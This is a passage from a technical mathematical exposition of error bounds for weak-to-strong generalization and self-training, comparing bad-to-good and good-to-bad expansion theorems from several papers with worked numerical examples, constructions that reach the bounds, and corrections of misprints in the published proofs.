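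Since c_bg cannot exceed 1, b can be above 1 only if the teacher is right more often than wrong. This version therefore applies to teachers with error rates up to one half, while Theorem 4.3 covers only those up to one third. It is weak near one half. At α = 0.4, even c_bg = 1 gives only b = 1.5.

The published form of this result is Theorem A.2 of Wei and colleagues, from which they derive Lemma 4.2. Lang and colleagues restate it with relative constants as their Theorem C.2. Both versions include a size threshold. In the relative version, subsets that make up no more than a share q of the bad points need not expand. The student has to satisfy

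D ≤ α(1 + q(b − 1)),

and the conclusion is

e ≤ 2qα + D − α.

Comparing this with e = D − α + 2u shows that the theorem amounts to u ≤ qα, which means that the surviving errors cannot exceed the exempt size. If u were above qα, the surviving errors would have to expand, and m would exceed bu. Then D would exceed α + (b − 1)u, which is more than α + (b − 1)qα, and the student would violate the condition on D.

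Theorem A.2 instead measures growth additively. It requires each non-exempt subset to have good neighbours whose mass exceeds the subset's own by a fixed margin, and it allows the student's D to exceed α by up to that margin. Lang and colleagues prove that, for a positive margin, this condition already implies b > 1 for the subsets that must expand. The need for more than one good neighbour per bad point therefore does not come from their translation into relative constants.

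### What a disagreement below α reveals

A disagreement D below α shows that the condition m ≥ 3u fails, as noted earlier, and the same is true of m ≥ bu for any b above 1. The sharper count extends this test to growth within the class. When D is below α, the student has fewer new errors than surviving ones, so its total error is below 2u. If the student is fully robust, the neighbourhood of the surviving errors consists entirely of errors, so its mass is also below 2u and k must be below 2.

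The student in the first table has D = 0.18, while α = 0.2. If it is fully robust, its class cannot have k = 5, or even k = 2. Lemma 4.2 also shows the contradiction at k = 5. It gives a bound of 0.18 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.07, which is below the student's actual error of 0.08, so an assumption must have failed.

The test would be weaker if it relied on the lemma alone. Wei and colleagues note that their objective is never negative, which means that D is at least α(k − 1)/(k + 1) for a robust student. At k = 5 and α = 0.2, this lower bound is 0.133, so a disagreement of 0.18 would pass.

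The test also works without separating the classes, because if D is below α over the whole dataset, it is below α in at least one class, and the assumptions fail there. The test can show that the assumptions fail but not that they hold. A student with D above α may still have surviving errors that reach no good points, if it has made enough unrelated new errors.

A size threshold allows D to fall below α. If subsets of up to a share q of the bad points need not expand, a robust student can keep that share of the teacher's errors without making new ones, and D can fall to α(1 − q). For D = 0.18 and α = 0.2, q would have to be at least 0.1. The student in the table kept a quarter of the teacher's errors and made fewer new errors than it kept, so q would have to be at least 0.25. With q = 0.25, Theorem C.2 gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.08, which equals the student's error.

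### Students that do not minimise disagreement

Lang and colleagues use Blum and Mitchell's setting, where the student's view is independent of the teacher's, to argue that Theorem C.2 covers too few students. In this setting, the student is robust and the expansion constant of 1 holds for sets of every size, so q = 0 and the theorem's condition reduces to D ≤ α. But no student here can have D below α, so the theorem would apply only to students with D = α, and these make no errors.

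This would be a serious limitation in practice, because a student trained on a finite sample may come close to the minimum but is not guaranteed to reach it. Lang and colleagues contrast this with their own correction theorem, which in the same setting covers every student with D up to 1 − α and reproduces the relation e ≤ (D − α)/(1 − 2α).

Their conclusion is correct for q = 0. But if every set expands, then in particular every set above any chosen size expands, because a higher threshold only exempts more sets from the requirement. The theorem therefore holds for every q from 0 to 1, and each student can have the q that suits it. The smallest one that satisfies the condition is

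q = (D − α)/(α(b − 1)).

Putting it into the conclusion gives

e ≤ 2(D − α)/(b − 1) + D − α = (D − α)(b + 1)/(b − 1),

the bound derived above from m ≥ bu. With independent views, b = (1 − α)/α, and the factor (b + 1)/(b − 1) equals 1/(1 − 2α). The result is the relation of Blum and Mitchell again, for every student with D up to 1 − α, where q reaches 1. Lang and colleagues do not make this choice of q, so the equivalence is an observation about their theorem and not one of their published results.

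For α = 0.2, b is 4, and the student with D = 0.26 needs q = 0.06/(0.2 × 3) = 0.1. The condition is then D ≤ 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26, which the student just meets. The bound is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.10, which is the student's exact error under independence. The student gets a tenth of the bad points wrong, which is the largest share that the chosen q exempts.

The definition of relative expansion requires a neighbourhood strictly larger than the constant times the set, but independent views give exact equality when the constant is 1. The constant must therefore be slightly below 1, and the figures above are the limit as it approaches 1.

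In proving Lemma 4.2, Wei and colleagues also choose the size threshold to fit the student's disagreement instead of fixing it in advance. This turns a theorem about a fixed threshold into a bound for every D. In the notation used here, they set q to D/(α(k − 1)), so u ≤ qα becomes u ≤ D/(k − 1). Lang and colleagues restated the earlier, fixed-threshold theorem and compared their own result with it.

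A second criticism, from Lang and colleagues, is that the amount of expansion appears in the conditions of Theorem C.2 but not in its bound, so more expansion does not visibly improve the guarantee. Choosing q to depend on D addresses this by bringing the factor (b + 1)/(b − 1), which falls as b rises, into the bound. At D = 0.26 and α = 0.2, the bound is 0.18 for b = 2, 0.12 for b = 3 and 0.10 for b = 4.

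No choice of q helps when b is 1 or less, because there are then too few good neighbours for a surviving error to add more disagreement than it avoids. Lang and colleagues measured a c_bg below the required α/(1 − α) in one of the two classes of their film reviews. Their own correction theorem avoids this requirement by starting from the good points.

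## Expansion into the teacher's mistakes

A group of bad reviews with no good neighbours makes the bad-to-good constant zero, unless a size threshold exempts the group. Lang and colleagues start from the good points that the student gets right and count the bad points near them, so such a group only weakens their guarantee.

The student is again fully robust (ρ = 0), and c now stands for the good-to-bad constant c_gb.

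### How right answers spread

One example in the paper is a negative review with the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden." The two-word rule labels the review positive because of "incredible", so it is a bad point. A paraphrase with "horrible" in place of "incredible" is a good point. A student that classifies the paraphrase as negative and gives neighbours the same label must also classify the original as negative, even though its training label is positive.

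The same argument works for a whole class. The student gets a share (1 − α − m)/(1 − α) of the good points right. By expansion, the neighbours of these points make up at least c times that share of the bad points, and a robust student gets all of those neighbours right too. The corrected bad points have mass α − u, so

(α − u)/α ≥ c · (1 − α − m)/(1 − α).

With c = 0.75, a student that gets 640 of the 800 good reviews right (80%) must correct at least 120 of the 200 bad ones (60%).

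Lang and colleagues say this inequality already shows correction, because it guarantees that the student is right on some points where the teacher is wrong. It does not yet bound the student's total error. The student with 120 corrections also makes 160 new errors, so its error is 0.24, higher than the teacher's 0.2.

### From corrections to a bound on the error

To get a bound on e, the first step is to replace the share of good points the student gets right with its overall accuracy, 1 − e. This accuracy is an average of the student's accuracy on good points, with weight 1 − α, and on bad points, with weight α. Since the accuracy on good points is at most 1/c times the accuracy on bad points,

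(α − u)/α ≥ c'(1 − e), where c' = c/(1 − α + cα).

For α = 0.2 and c = 0.75, c' is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79.

The inequality gives u ≤ α − c'α(1 − e). Putting this into the identity e = D − α + 2u leads to

e ≤ D + α − 2c'α(1 − e).

The error appears on both sides because a student with fewer errors has more right answers to spread. Collecting the terms in e gives

e ≤ [D − α(2c' − 1)]/(1 − 2c'α),

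which is Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues for a fully robust student. When c = 1, c' is also 1, and the bound is (D − α)/(1 − 2α), the relation for independent views.

The published proof is longer because every line includes the term for non-robust points. It uses only the fact that corrections and new errors are both disagreements, not the two-class identity, so the result holds for any number of classes.

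The student in the first table, with D = 0.18, gets 96% of the good reviews and 75% of the bad ones right, which is compatible with c = 0.75. With that c, Theorem B.1 bounds its error at 0.094, and its actual error is 0.08. For the second student, with D = 0.26, the bound is 0.211, slightly above the teacher's error.

These figures depend on an accurate α. If someone enters 0.22 for the first student instead of the true 0.2, the bound drops to 0.078, which is below the student's actual error.

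### The worst case in the plane

In the plane of surviving errors u and new errors m, good-to-bad expansion corresponds to a straight line from (α(1 − c), 0) to (α, 1 − α). At the lower end, the student gets every good point right and corrects only the guaranteed share c of the bad points. At the upper end, it gets every point wrong, and with no good points right, expansion guarantees no corrections. Every robust student lies on this line or to the left of it.

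The line has slope (1 − α)/(cα), which is 5.3 for α = 0.2 and c = 0.75. To improve on the triangle inequality, it has to be steeper than the lines of constant D, which have slope 1. This holds when cα < 1 − α, and because c is at most 1, any teacher that is right more often than wrong satisfies it. A smaller c makes the line steeper but also moves its lower end to the right, so the bound is weaker overall.

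This is the main advantage over bad-to-good expansion, where each bad point must have more than one good neighbour on average before the bound improves on the triangle inequality. The difference arises because the two constraint lines have different endpoints. The bad-to-good line starts at the origin, so its slope alone determines whether it crosses a line of constant D. The good-to-bad line ends at the corner where the student gets everything wrong, and any positive c puts its lower end to the left of u = α.

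If D is between cα and 1 − α, a line of constant D crosses the constraint line between its two ends. Theorem B.1 gives the error at this crossing, so its bound is the exact maximum of u + m for the given α, c and D, not merely an upper limit. Lang and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from their inequality and the identity for e.

At D = 1 − α, Theorem B.1 and the triangle inequality both give a bound of 1. For smaller D, the bound from Theorem B.1 is always smaller, because it falls faster as D decreases. For larger D, the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

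The derivation does not need the teacher to be right more often than wrong, although Lang and colleagues assume it. If the teacher mislabels 60% of a class (α = 0.6) and c is 0.5, then cα is 0.3, which is still below 1 − α = 0.4. A robust student with D = 0.3 then has an error of at most 0.3, half the teacher's error.

### Data that reach the bound

The following construction, which is not in the paper, shows that some data allow the worst case. If no real data allowed it, the bound could be exact in the plane and still be loose in practice.

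Take the 1,000 reviews and let the 800 good ones and 150 of the bad ones all be neighbours of each other. The other 50 bad reviews have no neighbours. Any group of good reviews, even a single one, reaches the same 150 bad reviews, or 75% of the bad points. The most demanding group is the whole set of 800, which allows c to be 0.75. (The definition requires slightly more than c times the share, so c must be just below 0.75, and the figures here are the limit.)

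A student that gets the 950 connected reviews right and copies the teacher on the 50 isolated ones is fully robust. It disagrees with the teacher on the 150 reviews it corrected, so D = 0.15, and its error is 0.05. Theorem B.1 gives a bound of (0.15 − 0.116)/0.684 = 0.05, which equals the true error. The triangle inequality gives a bound of 0.35.

Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 does not apply to these data because the 50 isolated reviews do not expand. The bad-to-good theorem with a size threshold does apply, and it also gives 0.05 if the threshold q exempts a quarter of the bad points. But q has to match the size of the isolated group. In Theorem B.1, the isolated reviews only lower c from 1 to 0.75.

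With a single connected group, the bound is exact only at D = 0.15. Thirteen separate copies of these data can make it exact at a higher D. The 13,000 reviews then consist of thirteen groups, each with 800 good and 150 bad reviews, plus 650 isolated bad reviews. The constant c is still 0.75, because good reviews from j of the groups make up at most j/13 of all good reviews and reach 0.75 × j/13 of the bad ones.

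Suppose a student gets twelve groups right, gets the thirteenth entirely wrong and copies the teacher on the isolated reviews. Its results are as follows:

| | Number of reviews | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews corrected | 1,800 | 0.138 |
| New errors | 800 | 0.062 |
| Disagreement D | 2,600 | 0.200 |
| Surviving errors | 800 | 0.062 |
| Total error e | 1,600 | 0.123 |

Theorem B.1 also gives 0.123 for D = 0.2. Groups of other sizes, with the same mix of good and bad reviews, produce a student whose error equals the bound for every D between cα and 1 − α. No theorem that uses only α, c and D can therefore give a tighter bound than Theorem B.1. For a fully robust student, by contrast, a sharper count can improve on Wei and colleagues' Lemma 4.2.

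### Why a perfect student gets a worse bound

A perfect student corrects all 200 bad reviews, so it has D = 0.2 and e = 0. Theorem B.1 gives it a bound of 0.123. The student that leaves the 50 isolated reviews uncorrected has D = 0.15 and gets a smaller bound, 0.05, even though it is less accurate.

With the thirteen groups, for example, the perfect student and the student that gets a whole group wrong both have D = 0.2. The theorem's bound depends on the student only through D, so both students get the same bound, and it has to be valid for the worse one.

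Training to minimise D would not favour the perfect student here either, because a student can copy the teacher's errors on isolated bad points without adding to D.

The bound for the perfect student has another use. If the perfect student is one of the candidates, the student with the lowest D among fully robust ones has a D of at most α. Setting D = α in Theorem B.1 therefore gives a guarantee for the trained student before anyone has measured its disagreement:

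e ≤ 2α(1 − α)(1 − c)/(1 − α − cα).

This is the counterpart of Wei and colleagues' 2α/(k − 1), though Lang and colleagues do not write it out. It is below α only if c exceeds (1 − α)/(2 − 3α), so c must exceed 0.57 for α = 0.2 and 0.75 for α = 0.4. Any positive c improves on the triangle inequality, but guaranteeing correction in advance requires much more expansion.

### The lowest possible bound and the correction threshold

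Suppose a robust student gets a share g of the good points right. It corrects at least cg of the bad points and makes new errors on the remaining good points, so

D ≥ cαg + (1 − α)(1 − g).

Because cα is smaller than 1 − α, the right-hand side is lowest when g = 1. A robust student therefore has

D ≥ cα.

If a student's measured D is below cα, either the student is not fully robust or the data do not expand this well. For the reviews with c = 0.75, this limit is 0.15. A student that copies its teacher exactly has D = 0, which is always below the limit.

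The bound in Theorem B.1 rises with D, so its lowest value is at D = cα, where it equals

α(1 − c).

With c = 0.75 it cannot be lower than 0.05. This is because, if the perfect student is in the model class, the set of all good points must expand, so c cannot exceed the share of bad points that have a good neighbour. The bad points without good neighbours therefore have mass at most α(1 − c), and a robust student can get all of them wrong without affecting the rest. In the example, these are the 50 isolated reviews.

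Theorem B.1 certifies correction when its bound is below α. Solving for D gives the condition

D < 2αc(1 − α)/(1 − α + cα).

The next table lists both limits for α = 0.2, along with the bound for a perfect student.

| c | Lowest possible D | Lowest possible bound | Correction certified for D below | Bound at D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.094 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.178 | 0.229 |
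| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.123 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.294 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.320 | 0 |

For every positive c, some values of D guarantee correction, but when c is small, those values are far below α. With c = 0.25, the guarantee covers only students that disagree with the teacher on between 5% and 9.4% of the class. A robust student in this range must have corrected some bad points, and because D is small, it can have made few new errors.

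A D below α is therefore compatible with all the assumptions of this bound, as long as D is at least cα, and it leads to the best guarantees. Under bad-to-good expansion, it meant that bad points had too few good neighbours or that the student was not robust. The student in the first table, with D = 0.18, violates the conditions of the earlier bounds but gets a useful bound from this one.

Other work also links the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) treats training on weak labels as a projection of the teacher onto the set of models the student can represent. Its main conclusion is that the disagreement between student and teacher characterises the gain. In the error counts used here, with two classes, the gain is

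α − e = D − 2m.

The gain equals the disagreement D only if the student makes no new errors. At D = cα, a robust student is certain to make none, because all of its disagreement must be corrections. As D rises, more of it could be new errors, and the guaranteed gain shrinks by about 1.46 percentage points for each additional percentage point of D when α = 0.2 and c = 0.75.

### The simpler Theorem 4.1

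The main text of the paper presents a shorter bound, Theorem 4.1. For a fully robust student it is

e ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2).

This looks like the triangle inequality with a reduced coefficient on α. The 3/2 comes from Corollary B.1, a simplified form of Theorem B.1 with an adjustable number Δ:

e ≤ D + α(1 − 2cΔ), if D ≤ cαΔ + (1 − α)(1 − Δ).

Lang and colleagues set Δ to 3/4, which they describe as small enough for the condition to hold in their experiments. They introduce Δ only to simplify the algebra, but any robust student that satisfies the condition must get at least a share Δ of the good points right. The condition on D has the same form as the lower limit on D above, with Δ in place of g, so a smaller share would push D higher than the condition allows. The student then corrects at least a share cΔ of the bad points, so u is at most α(1 − cΔ). Putting this into e = D − α + 2u gives the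 corollary.

Theorem 4.1 therefore uses the fact that the student gets at least three quarters of the good points right, even when its D shows that it gets more right. The largest Δ that the condition allows is

Δ = (1 − α − D)/(1 − α − cα),

and with this value the corollary becomes Theorem B.1 again. For α = 0.2 and c = 0.75, the bounds compare as follows.

| D | Largest Δ | Theorem B.1 | Theorem 4.1 | Triangle inequality |
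|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.155 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.123 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.211 | 0.235 | 0.46 |
| 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.51 |

The two theorems agree only where the largest Δ is 3/4, at a D of about 0.31, and by that point neither guarantees correction. The simplification loosens the bound most at low D, where the guarantees matter most. For the student that leaves the 50 isolated reviews uncorrected, Theorem 4.1 gives a bound 2.5 times the student's actual error.

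Since D is at least cα, the lowest bound Theorem 4.1 can give is α(1 − c/2). Even with perfect expansion (c = 1), this is half the teacher's error, whereas the bound in Theorem B.1 can reach zero. Theorem 4.1 also guarantees correction for fewer students, only those with D below 3cα/2. In the example, that limit is 0.225, compared with 0.253 for Theorem B.1.

Later papers tend to cite the simpler version. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) restates its conditions as a theoretical explanation of weak-to-strong generalization. According to that paper, the student's error can be significantly lower than α when c is large and the disagreement and non-robust mass are minimal. But a large c also prevents a robust student from having a small D, so Theorem 4.1 can guarantee the correction of at most half of the teacher's error. Anyone who has measured α, c and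 D can use Theorem B.1 instead with no extra work.

### An error in the proof that does not affect the theorem

Good-to-bad expansion also has a size threshold: sets that make up no more than a share q of the good points need not expand. In Theorem B.1, q does not appear in the bound, but a fully robust student must satisfy

D ≤ 1 − q − α.

Lemma B.3 uses this condition to show that the good points the student gets right make up more than a fraction q of all good points, so that expansion applies to them. New errors are disagreements, so their mass within the class is at most D. The proof should divide this bound by 1 − α to turn it into a share of the good points, but it multiplies by 1 − α. Lang and colleagues make this mistake in both the May 2024 preprint and the version published at NeurIPS later that year.

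Under the printed bound, the student's accuracy on good points is at least q + α(2 − q − α), which is 44% for α = 0.2 and q = 0.1. But a student with 700 new errors and no other disagreements meets the condition D ≤ 0.7 and gets only 100 of the 800 good reviews right, or 12.5%.

With the division in place, the calculation is

1 − D/(1 − α) ≥ 1 − (1 − q − α)/(1 − α) = q/(1 − α).

For q above 0, this is larger than q, so the lemma holds. In the example it gives 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%, the student's exact share. For q = 0, the lemma can fail only when a student with D = 1 − α gets every good point wrong. Even then, the next inequality in the proof only requires the corrected share to be at least zero, which is always true. Theorem B.1 therefore still holds for both q above 0 and q = 0.

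The correct calculation allows a slightly weaker condition, because the share is above q whenever D is below (1 − α)(1 − q). If the threshold is half of the good points (q = 0.5) and α = 0.2, the published theorem covers students with D up to 0.3, and the weaker condition extends this to any D below 0.4.

The condition q < ¾(1 − 2α) in Theorem 4.1 serves the same purpose. Together with the theorem's limit on D, (1 − α + 3cα)/4, it ensures that D ≤ 1 − q − α. The condition is stricter for worse teachers. The threshold q must be below 0.45 when α = 0.2 and below 0.15 when α = 0.4.

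### Can expansion rule out copying?

The NeurIPS version leaves Theorems 4.1 and B.1 unchanged but adds Proposition 4.1. This proposition states that the expansion conditions of Theorem 4.1 cannot hold if the student's model class contains a model that copies the teacher exactly.

If a good point has a bad neighbour, the copying model gives the two points different answers, so it is not robust at the good point. The good points where the copying model is robust therefore have no bad neighbours, which appears to violate expansion.

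But the definition only requires expansion from sets larger than the threshold q. In the example with the isolated reviews, every good review has bad neighbours, so the copying model's set of robust good points is empty, and an empty set is exempt even when q = 0. Every non-empty set of good reviews reaches 75% of the bad ones, so the expansion conditions hold for any model class, including one that contains the copying model. The proposition needs the further assumption that good points without bad neighbours make up more than a fraction q of the good points.

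This gap does not affect the error bounds. The full condition of Theorem B.1 limits the share of points where the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust. That limit is 0.8 here, and the copying model's share is 0.95 because it is non-robust on all 950 connected reviews. The robustness requirement therefore excludes the copying model in this example, and a theorem for robust students gives no bound for a network that copies its teacher.

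Lang and colleagues use the proposition to explain how the choice of student model affects their bounds. A richer class can fit the weak labels more easily, so it may have less expansion, but it may also have a lower D. This trade-off exists even without the proposition, because enlarging the class adds sets that must expand, so c can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. Suppose a richer model lowers D from 0.18 to 0.15 on the film reviews while c falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The bound then rises from 0.094 to 0.121, even though the student fits its training labels better.

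## Bounds from which the teacher's error disappears

In Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues, the bound on the student's error is 2α/(k − 1) even when no transformation crosses a class boundary. Other expansion theorems have no such term, so their bounds go to zero with the separation failure μ even if the teacher's error stays the same. Two of them apply expansion to all of the student's mistakes, not only those it shares with the teacher, and a third assumes that the starting labels are all correct.

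### Mistakes that contain their own neighbours

A fully robust student gives neighbouring points the same answer. Within one true class, every neighbour of a mistake is therefore also a mistake, so the set of all the student's mistakes in that class cannot grow when its neighbours in the class are added.

Theorem 4.3 assumes that every set with mass up to ā has a neighbourhood with at least k times its mass, where ā is the teacher's error in its worst class. All neighbours of the student's mistakes are also mistakes, so the mistake set in a class cannot have a mass between 0 and ā. If its mass is larger than ā, it contains a subset of mass ā and that subset's neighbourhood, which has mass at least kā. So the student either makes no mistakes in the class or gets at least a share kā of it wrong.

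For the thousand reviews with α = 0.2 and k = 5, the neighbourhood of any 200 reviews contains all 1,000. So a fully robust student gets either every review right, with D = 0.2, or every review wrong, with D = 0.8. No fully robust student on these data can have D = 0.26, the value for which Lemma 4.2 gave a bound of 0.19 and the sharper count gave 0.10. Neither count excludes this value, because both apply expansion once, to the surviving errors, and not again to the new errors.

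Much weaker growth is enough if larger sets also expand. Suppose every set of up to half a class grows by some factor above 1, such as 1.01. The reviews in a class that get the same answer from a fully robust student contain all their neighbours, so this set cannot grow and must be either empty or more than half the class. Only one answer can cover more than half, so the student gives the whole class that answer. The teacher's labels are needed only to determine which answer it is. If the teacher mislabels 49% of the positive reviews, a student that calls them all positive has D = 0.49 and one that calls them all negative has D = 0.51, so minimising D still selects the correct student.

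### Learning the classes without a teacher

Theorem 3.6 of Wei and colleagues uses no teacher at all. The student sees only unlabelled examples and minimises its non-robust mass ρ. A student that calls every review positive would have ρ = 0, so the theorem also requires each label to cover more than max{2/(k − 1), 2} · ρ of the examples. If every set of up to half a class grows by a factor k > 1, then

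e ≤ max{k/(k − 1), 2} · μ,

up to a renaming of the classes. The student may sort the reviews into the right two piles and swap their names, because nothing in unlabelled data reveals which pile is the positive one.

The smallest true class must have mass above max{2/(k − 1), 2} · μ, so that the perfect student meets the requirement on label sizes. With k = 1.5 and μ = 0.005, that is more than 2% of the data, so the theorem would not apply to a spam classifier if spam made up 1% of all messages.

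The proof shows that each label covers more than half of the robust examples in some true class. Two labels cannot do this in the same class, so labels and classes pair off one to one. The robust mistakes then make up at most half of each class, so they must expand, and the neighbours they gain can only be non-robust examples. For k up to 2, these neighbours have at least (k − 1) times the mass of the robust mistakes, so the robust mistakes have mass at most ρ/(k − 1). Adding the mass ρ of the non-robust examples gives a total error of at most kρ/(k − 1). Since the perfect student has ρ ≤ μ, the student with the lowest ρ also has ρ ≤ μ.

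The bound stops improving at k = 2 because a set that fills half a class can at most double in size. The paper's proof supports a slightly better result than the one stated, with the factor k/(k − 1) holding for every k if less than half of each class is non-robust. This is because if the neighbourhood of the robust mistakes were the whole class, at least half of the class would be non-robust.

For the Gaussian clouds at the smaller radius, k is 1.5 and the theorem bounds the error by 3μ. Theorem 4.3 requires the larger radius, where μ is higher.

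Expansion up to half a class is also a strong assumption because it fails when a class splits into unconnected groups, even if each group expands well internally. For example, if some positive reviews are in English and the rest are in French, and no paraphrase changes the language, the smaller group has no neighbours outside itself.

### A teacher that only has to be right on balance

Cai, Gao, Lee and Lei allow for such classes in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*. They divide each class into subpopulations, such as the breeds within a class of dogs, and require growth by a factor k > 1 only for sets of up to half a subpopulation. But they also require the teacher to be informative in every subpopulation, meaning that the share it labels correctly must exceed the share it gives to any one wrong label by a margin γ. The student minimises its disagreement with the teacher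 subject to ρ ≤ μ.

Their main theorem is about a teacher that labels one set of data, the source, and a student that has to do well on another, the target. The teacher may be wrong on all of the target. The student's error there is at most

max{(k + 1)/(k − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ,

where r is the largest factor by which any subpopulation's share of the data grows from source to target. If motorcycles rise from 50% to 90% of the vehicles, for example, and the share of vehicles stays the same, r is 1.8. When source and target are the same data, 4 replaces 8r.

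For the reviews, suppose the teacher's error is 0.2 in both classes and each class is a single subpopulation. Then γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and with k = 5 the bound is 20μ. The teacher's error is no longer a separate term, but it still affects the bound through γ, which equals 1 − 2α when there are two classes. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.49 would raise the bound from 20μ to 600μ.

A short count shows where γ comes from. In each subpopulation, take the student's most common answer on robust examples, and call every example with a different answer a minority example. The closure argument limits the total mass C of minority examples to max{(k + 1)/(k − 1), 3} · μ. (The factor is larger than in Theorem 3.6 because, with many labels, the minority answers together can exceed half of a subpopulation, so the proof splits them into two groups.)

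If the most common answer is right, the student's disagreement in that subpopulation is at least the teacher's error there, minus the share of minority examples. If it is wrong, the disagreement is higher by at least γ. The perfect student is one of the candidates, so the trained student's overall disagreement is at most α. The subpopulations with a wrong answer can therefore have a total mass of at most C/γ. All remaining errors are minority examples, which gives

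e ≤ C + C/γ.

This count is not in the paper, whose proof arrives at 4C/γ. For the reviews it lowers the bound from 20μ to 8μ.

The margin has to hold everywhere, so there can be no isolated subpopulation on which the teacher is entirely wrong. The bound of Lang and colleagues allows such subpopulations.

Whoever trains the student must also choose μ. Setting it below the true separation failure excludes the perfect student and voids the guarantee, while setting it ten times too high makes the bound ten times looser.

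Theorem 2.2, a second version of the theorem, contains a misprint. It assumes additive growth, which means that sets above a size q must gain neighbours of mass at least μ, or at least their own mass if that is smaller. The printed bound is (2 max{q, μ} + μ) · 8rμ/γ, but the paper's lemmas and the finite-data version of the theorem both give this expression without the μ after 8r. With q = 0.01, μ = 0.001, r = 1 and γ = 0.6, the correct bound is 0.28, while the printed one is 0.00028.

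Cai and colleagues tested the approach on images from 30 broad categories, with different subcategories in the source and the target. Training on the source alone gave 56.7% accuracy on the target. FixMatch, which trains a classifier to give the same prediction for lightly and heavily altered versions of an image, raised this to 72.6%. The better of two methods that align the two sets of data reached 64.0%. With FixMatch, accuracy on the source fell from 91.9% to 90.9%, although the theory allows for improvement there too. The experiment supports the method, but testing the size of the bound would require values for k, μ and γ.

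### Removing α from Theorem 4.3

Cai and colleagues attribute the absence of α to their training rule, which strictly enforces consistency, whereas Theorem 4.3 allows a trade-off between consistency and agreement with the teacher. But the sharper count already removed α for fully robust students under the assumptions of Theorem 4.3. The following extension, which is in neither paper, also covers inconsistent students.

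Let v be the mass of the surviving errors at which the student is robust. Their neighbourhood has mass at least kv, and every robust example in it is also a mistake. Apart from the surviving errors themselves, it can contain only new errors and non-robust examples, so (k − 1)v ≤ m + ρ. The other surviving errors are non-robust, so u ≤ v + ρ. Together these give

m ≥ (k − 1)u − kρ.

This is the constraint of the sharper count with an allowance for inconsistency, and it contains no α. For k > 2, combining it with e = D − α + 2u gives

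e ≤ k(D − α + 2ρ)/(k − 2).

A student trained under the rule of Cai and colleagues has D ≤ α and ρ ≤ μ, so its error is at most 2kμ/(k − 2). The bound requires growth above 2, but only for sets no larger than ā.

The student in Theorem 4.3 minimises a weighted sum of D and ρ. Comparing its value with the perfect student's gives

(k + 1)(D − α) + 2kρ ≤ 2kμ.

By the constraint on m, the left-hand side is at least (k − 3)e. For k > 3, the condition that Theorem 4.3 already imposes, the error is therefore at most

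2kμ/(k − 3).

If μ = 0, the trained student makes no errors. The term 2α/(k − 1) comes from the published proof, not from the data or the training objective. The table compares the bounds for k = 5 and two equally large classes, each with α = 0.2.

| Bound | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.3 as published | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Theorem 4.3 without α | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
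| Cai and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Theorem 3.6, up to renaming | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The α-free bounds depend heavily on μ. If 5% of the examples have transformations that cross a class boundary, only Theorem 3.6 guarantees an error below the teacher's, and it does not determine which label belongs to which class. The bound 2kμ/(k − 3) grows without limit as k approaches 3. Like Theorem 4.3 itself, it applies only to an exact minimiser.

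### A few true labels in place of the teacher

A small number of true labels can supply the names that Theorem 3.6 leaves open. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) assumes growth up to half a class and restricts training to networks that answer consistently on a large unlabelled sample. With K classes, the number of true labels needed is then of the order of K log K, however large the network is. Up to constant factors, the excess error is at most

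√(K log K/N + Kμ′/min{k − 1, 1}) + √(log(1/δ)/N),

where N is the number of true labels, μ′ is the largest non-robust mass among the permitted networks and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The inconsistency appears under a square root, so it costs more than in Theorem 3.6. Reducing it from 1% to 0.01% makes its contribution only ten times smaller, not a hundred.

*Cluster-aware Semi-supervised Learning* (Dong, Lei and colleagues, 2023) separates grouping the examples from labelling the groups. It defines a clustering error, the share of examples whose true class differs from the most common true class in their predicted group. Once this error is low, the number of true labels needed grows in proportion to the number of groups, up to a logarithmic factor. Consistency under expansion can make the clustering error low, and so can training the student to reproduce the teacher's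 similarity score for each pair of examples. With this second method the teacher supplies no labels, so it has no α, but its similarities must separate the true classes well.

All these results assume that training finds the best student. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that this assumption ignores how labels spread from one round of training to the next. If the transformations that link a bad point to good ones are rare, training has to sample many transformations before a correct label reaches the bad point. The neighbourhoods in the theorems do not distinguish between rare and common transformations.

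### Growth from labels that are never wrong

Balcan and colleagues do analyse the rounds. As in Blum and Mitchell's setting, each example has two views, with a classifier for each. A classifier either is confident that an example is positive or makes no prediction. In every round, both classifiers train on all examples that at least one of them was confident about, treating them as positive.

Their expansion condition concerns the positive examples on which exactly one classifier is confident, since the other can learn from these. For any pair of confident sets, the mass of these examples must be at least ε times the mass on which both classifiers are confident or the mass on which neither is, whichever is smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the data form clusters, and each cluster in one view is linked to only three in the other. A label spreads to a whole cluster, then to the linked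 clusters, and so on. If the views were independent, a single round would reach nearly the whole class.

As long as the jointly confident mass is no larger than the mass on which neither is confident, it grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round. With ε = 0.2 it doubles in about seven rounds. Later it grows by at least 1 + γ′ε/8, where γ′ is the share of positives not yet in it, so progress slows as the class fills up. To reach a final error e′ from an initial confident share p₀, the theorem requires a number of rounds of the order of

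(1/ε) · log(1/e′) + 1/(εp₀).

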